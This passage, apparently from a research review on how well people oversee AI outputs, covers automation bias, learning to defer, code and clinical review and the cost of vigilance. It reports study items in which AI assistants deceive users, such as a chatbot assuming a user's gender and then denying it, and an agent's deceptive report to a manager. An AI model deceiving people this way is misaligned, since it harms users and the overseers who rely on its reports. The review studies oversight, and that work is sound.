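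Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as covering rules that use only the partners' overall accuracy, but it also covers rules that use a calibrated probability for every case. It doesn't rule out synergy. A formula can work well in a particular hospital, and a team can get a guarantee if it knows that the partners' errors are independent or learns from past cases how their answers are related. Peng and colleagues also allow one exception, since it is always safe to follow a calibrated partner who is completely certain. One partner could therefore make all the decisions except when the other steps in to correct an obvious error. The break-even rule leads to the same arrangement when the AI is very accurate.

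### Handing over cases by confidence

Software can decide which cases to give a person instead of having them review everything, an approach called learning to defer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the best rule, which is to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. A person can do better than even the best possible AI if the person has information about the case that the AI lacks (discussed in a later section). *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) points out that handing over a case the AI is unsure about only helps if the person handles it better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to people whose reliability changes over time, so that the software compares the AI's reliability with the person's current reliability.

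In practice, each partner's chance of being right is unknown, so the software often relies on how confident they are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that included science problems, reading comprehension, fact-finding and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence, and online raters answered the same questions and stated theirs. The researchers used 40% of the questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose cut-offs for handing over a question, then tested the resulting rules on the other 952.

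The AI alone scored 68.9%, and the majority vote of the raters scored 49.9%. The opportunity was 8.9%, so a perfect chooser would have reached about 77.8%. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. This was less than a twentieth of the available gain, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

The rules left between 93% and 99% of the questions with the AI. The AI scored 19 points higher than the raters, so its answer was usually the better choice. On the 122 test questions where its confidence was lowest, the AI scored 37.7% and the raters 35.2%. Questions that were hard for the AI were often hard for the raters too. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 53.3% on these questions, but the AI's low confidence didn't show which answers to take from the raters.

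Confidence was least useful on tasks that involved spotting deception. In a sample drawn from all question types, Xu and colleagues found that a right answer had about an 80% chance of being given with more confidence than a wrong one. On the deception tasks, the chance was about 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the raters' and the AI's errors overlapped least on two of the three deception tasks. In one of them, the raters noticed when an assistant was coaxing someone into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links presented as study materials.

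Adjusting the confidence scores can't solve this problem. An AI that is right on 80% of questions and whose confidence is always 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Shi and colleagues had similar trouble with newer models and raters nearly as accurate as the AI. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and partners. Even when they picked the best handover rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the teams averaged 0.3 points below the better partner.

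Handing cases to people based on confidence can work, as it did in the fact-checking experiments described earlier, where the raters' accuracy was much closer to the AI's than in Xu and colleagues' study. That study used lay raters and one small model, so experts might have had more chances to improve on the AI's answers, especially on the science questions.

They also tried showing the raters the AI's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from raters adopting correct answers the AI already had, which doesn't increase the opportunity to improve on the AI's answers.

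The type of question may be a better guide than confidence to when a person can improve on an AI's answer. In the fact-finding tasks, all 12 questions that only the raters got right needed one simple search, such as finding the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The AI did better when a question required several linked facts. Shi and colleagues tested a language model that assigned questions to the raters or the AI based on their content. It kept more of the raters' corrections than a rule based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

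## How often do people catch AI errors?

In experiments, people catch from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of an AI's errors, and more often less than half than more than half. This share is *c* in the break-even rule, and it ranged from 29% to 86% in the seven clinical studies described earlier.

An overall average would mean little because researchers count caught errors in different ways. Some plant errors in an AI's advice and count how many people follow it. Others ask people questions that an AI has already got wrong. When researchers score by right answers, they count it as a miss if someone notices that an answer looks odd but doesn't find the right one.

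### When an AI helps with the checking

Shi and colleagues measured how this share changes when people have an AI's help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on their 3,957 questions. For each question, three raters answered alone, three with help from Sonnet and three with help from Gemini. Each group's answer was the most common one among its three raters.

Sonnet gave the rater up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The answers were in random order, and the rater wasn't shown which one Sonnet had ranked first. Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

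| Kind of help | Accuracy on all questions | On questions the AI got wrong | On questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

The 36.7% is the opportunity from the previous section, 12.7% of all questions, as a share of the 34.7% that Sonnet got wrong.

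With help, the raters' overall accuracy barely moved, but they corrected far fewer errors. The average hides this because Sonnet got nearly two-thirds of the questions right, so a small gain on those questions can offset a large loss on the others:

$$0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1 \approx -0.8$$

The raters gained about 190 right answers on questions that Sonnet had already answered correctly, but lost about 220 on questions it got wrong. Those losses cut the number of Sonnet's errors they corrected from about 500 to about 280. With Gemini's help, the raters' average even rose by two points, but the share of errors they corrected fell by two-fifths.

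This comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 unassisted raters judged plans for household robots. They were right about 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the two groups with help, but a few unusually careful raters could account for that difference. The results for the two kinds of help also aren't independent, because both are compared with the same unassisted raters.

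Still, the raters with help did better on questions where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they had moved towards its answers. If they had only been less careful, they should have done worse on both kinds of question.

"Wrong" here refers to the answer that Sonnet or Gemini gave when working alone, which wasn't always what the raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped the raters. On one of these sets, Sonnet's lists lowered the raters' accuracy by 26.3 points.

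More direct evidence comes from cases where Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one. Among raters who chose an answer from the list, 11% chose the right one on questions about deception, and 16% did on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. In one deception case, a chatbot told a user that people of their demographic were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters working alone recognized this as deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's list did not, even though the list included the correct reading.

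Even without help, the kinds of errors the raters corrected depended on the task. In one group of questions, raters judged whether a simulated trading agent's report to its manager about a share purchase was deceptive. They correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had called deceptive, but caught none of the deceptive reports that Sonnet had missed. On household robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, raters refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have allowed, while Sonnet refused only two that the raters would have allowed.

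### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

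Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each participating doctor had received. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

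The doctors' first-choice diagnoses scored 90.5% and 76.1%. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't exactly the shares of cases that doctors got right. The copy of the trial's registration on MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, specifies 18 points for the best diagnosis and nine for a reasonable alternative.

Both groups received unaltered advice on three of the cases, which reduces the overall difference between them. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap in diagnostic reasoning on those cases would be about 28 points.

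The trial does not show whether doctors in the flawed-advice group did worse than they would have without AI, because both groups had access to it. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, describes only these two groups. If the doctors in the flawed-advice group would have scored 73% on their own, the flawed advice did no harm on average, and the gap between the groups shows only how much good advice helped. If they would have scored 80%, the flawed advice lowered their average score by about seven points. The trial doesn't give a catch rate either, because the averages include doctors who never consulted ChatGPT and so had no error to catch.

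*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment that did measure how people performed without AI. In this simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. We can't tell from this study how much of the gap in Qazi and colleagues' trial came from this kind of harm.

### Whether experience protects people

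A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues became a standard reference on this question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

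| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so testing only those cases would have shown little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to choose the right category, but even they chose a wrong one more than half the time. The product was simulated, so these figures show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how well they work with a real system.

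More recent experiments also find that experience helps people catch AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine people read 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in the arteries). On some scans, the AI mistakenly marked harmless variations. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

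These readers also worked without the AI, so the experiment separates the AI's effect from the difficulty of the scans. Even without it, all three groups suspected something in more than a third of these readings. But the very experienced group contributed only 30 readings, from a few people, so the result doesn't establish that experts are never misled by the AI's errors. Experts may also find a false alarm easier to dismiss than a wrong category, because the AI's mark shows exactly where to look.

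People who notice an AI error don't always act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiologists in training saw breast images with a language model's risk estimates, some of which were wrong. They gave each image a BI-RADS category and chose the patient's next step in care. The wrong estimates made their choices of care less accurate but did not significantly reduce their accuracy on the categories. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees had given the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's care to fit the estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right care, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. If the researchers had scored only the categories, they would have counted these trainees as having caught the error.

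### Reviewing code

Developers who work with AI-written code often miss security flaws. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers working with an AI assistant, and only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. Only one of those two did so without asking the AI. While reviewing code that let users update their profiles, this developer noticed that it took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending a different ID. The other developer asked the AI whether any concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack the developer hadn't thought of, in which a website is flooded with traffic. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

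Not all of this is due to the AI, because developers also leave flaws in code they write themselves. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Nobody produced a fully secure solution under either condition, even though they knew the researchers would evaluate security. Many didn't realize their finished code was insecure. Copilot did help them write code that worked, particularly on the harder tasks.

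A repair can falsely reassure a developer by passing the tests they can see while leaving the security flaw in place. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call this a "fake fix". They expect AI assistance to produce more fake fixes and have designed an experiment with hidden tests to find out. In their pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 repairs made by hand were fake fixes, compared with none of the 16 made with AI. A difference of two repairs could easily be chance, so it is still unclear whether AI makes this problem worse.

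Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a larger dataset on bugs in general in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They traced 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them. They chose 500 bugs that human reviewers caught before the change became part of the project and 500 that were found later. Because the researchers set this split, and because the data can't include bugs that nobody has found yet, the study doesn't show what share of all bugs reviewers catch. The changes also date from 2015 to 2026, so many predate coding agents.

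The data are more useful for showing what people add to an AI reviewer. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reviewed the same changes without being told that they contained bugs. Its five most important comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. It found 71.9% of all the bugs, and adding the human reviewers' findings raised this to 82.1%.

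The human reviewers therefore added about 10 percentage points. The published figures imply that the reviewers would have added about 20 points with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Yang and colleagues used as their starting point five months earlier. These calculations cover only known bugs and leave out the time developers lose on false alarms.

People and agents also tended to catch different bugs. Human reviewers were better than the agents at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs and problems that make software unreliable. A company that keeps human reviewers mainly to prevent disasters may be relying on them to find the kinds of bugs that the agents were better at catching.

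### Errors that need outside knowledge

A reviewer can find some errors by examining the output alone. The double refund at the online shop, for example, shows up when someone follows the code step by step. Other errors look wrong only to someone who knows a fact that the output doesn't contain.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on errors of this second kind. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance when a plane had passed its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, but the convention in aviation is to schedule it when the plane passes either limit. The program runs normally and its logic is consistent, so nothing in it suggests a mistake. Detection rates for such errors ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The experiment used only a few short programs and no human reviewers, but a person who didn't know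 the convention would have had just as little evidence of a mistake.

Bugs that reviewers can't spot from the code change alone may be more common inside companies than in public projects. Yang and colleagues classed 46.1% of the bugs in their open-source tasks as visible in the change itself, compared with 22.8% in two large private collections of code at one company. Finding the others required knowing the project, checking other files or running a test. The agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the change, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change. Human reviewers who know the project well might do better on the other bugs, but those who don't would have to look for the same missing information as the agents.

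Yet people can miss an error even when the evidence is in front of them. Shi and colleagues' results on the questions they held back for testing imply that, among the questions Sonnet got wrong, raters working alone were right on about 53% of those about fact-finding but only about 28% of those about deception. A transcript often contains the evidence needed to judge whether an assistant is being deceptive, whereas raters have to answer a factual question from memory or a search. But raters who make the effort to search can settle a factual question, and they have no similar way to look up whether a message is deceptive.

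The 28% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, since the deception questions had only two possible answers. The raters must have tended to make the same mistakes as Sonnet. The 53% is less certain because it is based on about 45 questions and nobody recorded which raters searched the web.

### False statements and omissions

Omissions may be particularly hard to find because, unlike false statements, they leave nothing on the page for a reviewer to question, according to *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes. To find an omission, reviewers have to know what should be in the note and check whether it is there.

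Doctors can be good at removing false statements about their own patients. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 notes that an AI had drafted for patients leaving an emergency department. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each edited the draft, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment. That is a catch rate of 83%, but for only one error.

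The 50 drafts also contained six omissions. To judge how serious these were, the researchers looked at notes the same six doctors had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those 36 notes, the doctor left out the same item as the AI. The researchers conclude that the items probably weren't critical to safety. It is also possible that doctors and the AI overlook the same things. Either way, we shouldn't expect these doctors to restore most of the missing items when they review a draft.

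*For the record* also reports that human review of speech recognition notes cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be close to the best case for a human reviewer, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence and a doctor who dictated the note can remember what they said. An AI that summarizes a whole consultation can write a false sentence that makes sense, or omit a symptom with no sign that anything is missing.

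Omissions also seem to be the more common problem in such summaries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, meaning content with no basis in the original consultation, and an omission rate of 3.45%. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. A clinic that counts only the false statements its doctors correct would therefore miss the more common kind of error, which its doctors probably also catch less often.

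The flaw in the profile-update code was also partly an omission, because the AI had left out a check on who was making the request. The code works for honest users, so a developer who tests it by editing their own profile will see nothing wrong. The developer who caught the flaw had to think of a request the code should reject.

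## Why do people stop checking?

People check an AI less when it is usually right, because other work competes for their attention and checking rarely finds an error. This is partly a sensible way to save effort. But people also miss errors they could easily have found, sometimes while looking straight at them.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little. Automation bias affects decisions, as when someone follows a system's wrong advice or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A developer at the online shop who merges a pull request without opening it is complacent, even if the code turns out to be fine. If the developer instead reads the code, wonders whether refunds work and then accepts the agent's wrong assurance that they do, that is automation bias.

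Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the founding experiment on complacency in 1993. Volunteers at a simple flight simulator kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, the volunteer had to notice and correct it. The system's reliability was either 87.5% or 56.25%. It stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

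Volunteers with the constant system noticed about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those with the variable system. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people with either system noticed nearly all the missed malfunctions, so the malfunctions were not hard to see. People overlooked them when they had other things to do and no reason to suspect the system.

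Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias in flight simulators. They distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem the system didn't report, from errors of commission, where they act on a wrong report. In a 1998 study, experienced airline pilots missed about 55% of the problems that no alarm announced, such as a new altitude that the system had loaded incorrectly. When the simulator gave a false warning of an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down, even though the other instruments contradicted the warning. Yet they had said that such a warning would not be enough by itself to establish a fire. About two-thirds of them remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

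A 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students who monitored a simulated flight with and without an automatic aid. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, and students without it responded to 97%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended a wrong action. Students followed the recommendation 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong and the researchers had told them the gauges were fully reliable.

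Wrong advice may do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to an aid that worked perfectly, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Accuracy fell much further when the advice was wrong. People who receive no advice at least know they have to work out the answer themselves.

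Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both lines of research and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because attention is central to both. In their model, experience with a reliable system leads people to pay less attention to information that could contradict it. They may not look at this information, or they may look without taking it in, as the pilots with false memories of a fire perhaps did. If nothing bad follows, they have even less reason to pay attention the next time. The review found that experts as well as beginners had both problems, and that simple practice did not remove complacency. Complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks at once, so this finding applies more to a developer supervising four agents than to a doctor studying one scan.

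### When errors are rare

Reviewing a good AI's work is also difficult because its errors are rare, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards, and it describes the effect as stubborn.

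If people missed AI errors as often as they missed these targets, a reviewer checking 1,000 answers from an AI that is wrong half the time would catch 465 of the 500 errors. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, they would catch seven of the 10 errors. The earlier break-even example assumed that a person keeps correcting 40% of errors as the AI improves from 90% to 99% accuracy. The rare-target effect suggests that this share would fall even if the remaining errors were no subtler than before. But reading code or a medical summary differs from searching a picture, so we can't assume the same percentages apply.

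One explanation is that people become more willing to answer "nothing there". This is partly reasonable, because the break-even rule requires stronger evidence to override a more accurate AI. Reviewers who follow this rule miss some real errors but also make fewer mistaken objections. Eye-tracking studies also suggest less deliberate causes. People often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one.

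Boredom may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the tendency to miss the T more often when it was rare. The researchers relied on people's own reports and did not control when minds wandered, so the causal claim needs more support. If it is right, reviewers miss rare errors mainly because they are thinking about something else, rather than because they are trying to avoid mistaken objections.

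Offering larger rewards for finding rare targets helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones. But even then, frequency influenced what people found more than reward did.

### Looking without acting

Even a reviewer who pays attention may fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 106 Volvo employees to supervise a car that drove itself around a test track behind another vehicle. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a stationary dummy car or a full garbage bag about three seconds away.

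The first 30 drivers got only brief instructions, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. For the other 76, the researchers added reminders to watch the road, and the car did nothing to avoid the obstacle. The reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle, a car or a bag, while looking at it.

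Explicit warnings did not solve the problem either. Sixty of these drivers were told in training that the car could not detect objects on the road, and 16 of them still crashed. Half of the 60 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the drivers who got reminders crashed, compared with seven of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to handle the obstacle, or had realized too late that it would not. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 among drivers who avoided the obstacle. They had apparently given more weight to half an hour of smooth driving than to their training.

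Attention still made a difference. The trained drivers who crashed were more likely to have glanced away in the final 15 seconds than those who did not crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), an analysis of 54 drivers from the same experiments, also linked crashing to three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared. The 28% is not an estimate for public roads, because there was no other traffic, researchers sat in the car and some drivers thought hitting the obstacle would be harmless.

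The experiments show that people can look at a hazard without being ready to act on it. To avoid the bag, a driver had to see it and understand that the car would not steer around it. Similarly, a developer might read every line of a change to the shop's payment system and still approve the double-refund bug, because they assume the agent has tested what happens when a customer presses "cancel" twice. A log showing that the developer opened every file would not reveal this assumption.

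### What vigilance costs

Employers can pay people to stay alert, but each caught error costs more as the AI improves. In research described by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose each check of an agent's work costs a reviewer $4 worth of time and effort, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Checking 1,000 pieces of work costs $4,000 however many errors there are:

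| AI's error rate | Errors in 1,000 | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80 | $50 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | $500 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 | $5,000 |

Whether this is worth paying depends on the harm an uncaught error does. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, *H* the harm from an uncaught error and *k* the cost of a check, then checking pays when

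$$(1-a)\,c\,H > k$$

If an uncaught error costs the shop $200, checking pays only when the AI's error rate is above 2.5%. If it costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%. The reviewer's skill matters too. With $200 at stake and an error rate of 5%, checking pays if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but not if they catch only 30%. These figures leave out right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

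The example so far assumes that the shop knows whether the reviewer has checked, but usually it sees only the result. Suppose it therefore pays a bonus for every piece of work that turns out to be right. With an AI that is 99% accurate, checking raises the chance of a bonus from 99% to 99.8%. A reviewer who cared only about money would put in $4 worth of effort only if the bonus were at least $500. The shop would then owe the bonus on 998 of 1,000 pieces of work, nearly all of which the AI had got right alone. It would pay $499,000 to catch eight errors. With an AI that is 90% accurate, a $50 bonus would be enough, and the shop would pay $49,000 to catch 80 errors.

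Paying $500 for each error found would bring the bill back to $4,000, but it would tempt reviewers to report trivial faults as errors. In practice, companies don't have to pay bonuses this large, because many reviewers also check out of pride in their work or fear of losing their jobs. According to the Wharton account, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails.

According to this account, a company may reasonably respond by delaying a better AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also led the experiment with consultants described earlier, ran an experiment with 181 recruiters that bears on the last option. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, writes that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions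 than those with a low-quality AI or none. But before buying a worse AI to keep its staff alert, a company should find out how well the better AI does alone.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while still reasoning about the problem. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, they used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten.

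In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

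The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the ones where people consulted it.

Having the chatbot also raised people's self-rated confidence, which averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

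Haste does not seem to be the main reason people stop checking. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about the same as the 74.6% among people with unlimited time. The time limit did make the puzzles harder, lowering accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% when people worked without the chatbot.

The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right:

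| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Reward and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. People also followed more of the chatbot's right answers, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and when the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was still about 19 points lower than without it. Since the same people got both reward and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

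### When it makes sense to check less

Some researchers doubt that "complacency" is the right word for much of this behaviour. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that many errors blamed on complacency may instead come from complex decisions under uncertainty, which depend on the case, the person's skill and the design of the computer aid. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers cannot call someone complacent until they have worked out how often an ideal operator would have checked.

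His objection applies to the 1993 experiment. The volunteers gave less attention to the gauges when they also had to steer and manage the fuel, which could have been a good use of limited attention. To show that they checked too little, the researchers would have had to compare the harm from a missed malfunction with the harm from worse steering. The pilots' response to the false engine fire is harder to defend as a way to save effort, because shutting down a working engine is a serious mistake and glancing at the other instruments would have taken very little effort.

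Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is more often right can be the best choice. Their first experiment gives this some support: people with access to the chatbot scored about 51% on average, compared with 45.8% for those working alone, even though it was wrong about half the time. If people followed the chatbot equally often regardless of its accuracy, access would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Participants also had no reason to suspect hidden instructions, and may have known from experience that ChatGPT usually solves such puzzles.

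The third experiment counts against a purely rational explanation. People with feedback could see when the chatbot's answers were wrong, and checking a puzzle about a bat and a ball takes a few seconds of arithmetic. They still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. People averaged 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it, so it was no help overall under these conditions. However, the rewards were small, and people had only seven puzzles in which to learn how reliable the chatbot was.

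The Volvo drivers who crashed had a different problem, because they were wrong about what the car would do. Steering around a garbage bag takes almost no effort, so they were not saving themselves work. Someone with a false belief about a system can correctly weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and still make the wrong choice.

Even when the belief is right, the person who saves the effort often doesn't bear the harm. A tired reviewer may be better off skipping a $4 check even though the shop could lose $10,000. The harm can also fall outside the company, as when a hospital saves on review and a patient receives the wrong treatment.

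People who stop checking also lose the information they would need to decide whether to start again. Suppose the shop's agent is right 99% of the time on small changes to the website, and the developer sensibly stops reviewing them. The shop then gives the agent work on a new payment system, where it is right only 90% of the time. A developer who reviews nothing may not notice the difference until customers complain. If the developer still checked 50 of the new changes carefully, they could expect to find up to five errors, compared with one at most at the old error rate.

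## What makes human checking work better?

People catch more of an AI's errors when something points them to the cases most likely to be wrong, and when software handles the checks that need no judgment. Asking people to think harder has helped less consistently. The evidence for all of this is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents, describes most earlier work as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or high-level argument.

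### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning that an AI makes mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about individual cases in a randomized trial of 72 doctors with training in AI. As in the 2025 trial described earlier, each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, this time version 5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

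One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points in the 2025 trial, so warnings might recover about half of such a loss, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

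The 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong recommendations. If the warnings helped only on the three wrong ones, the gain on those was about 15 points. But green lights may also have encouraged doctors to follow good advice. The same doctors received both the test result and the lights, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

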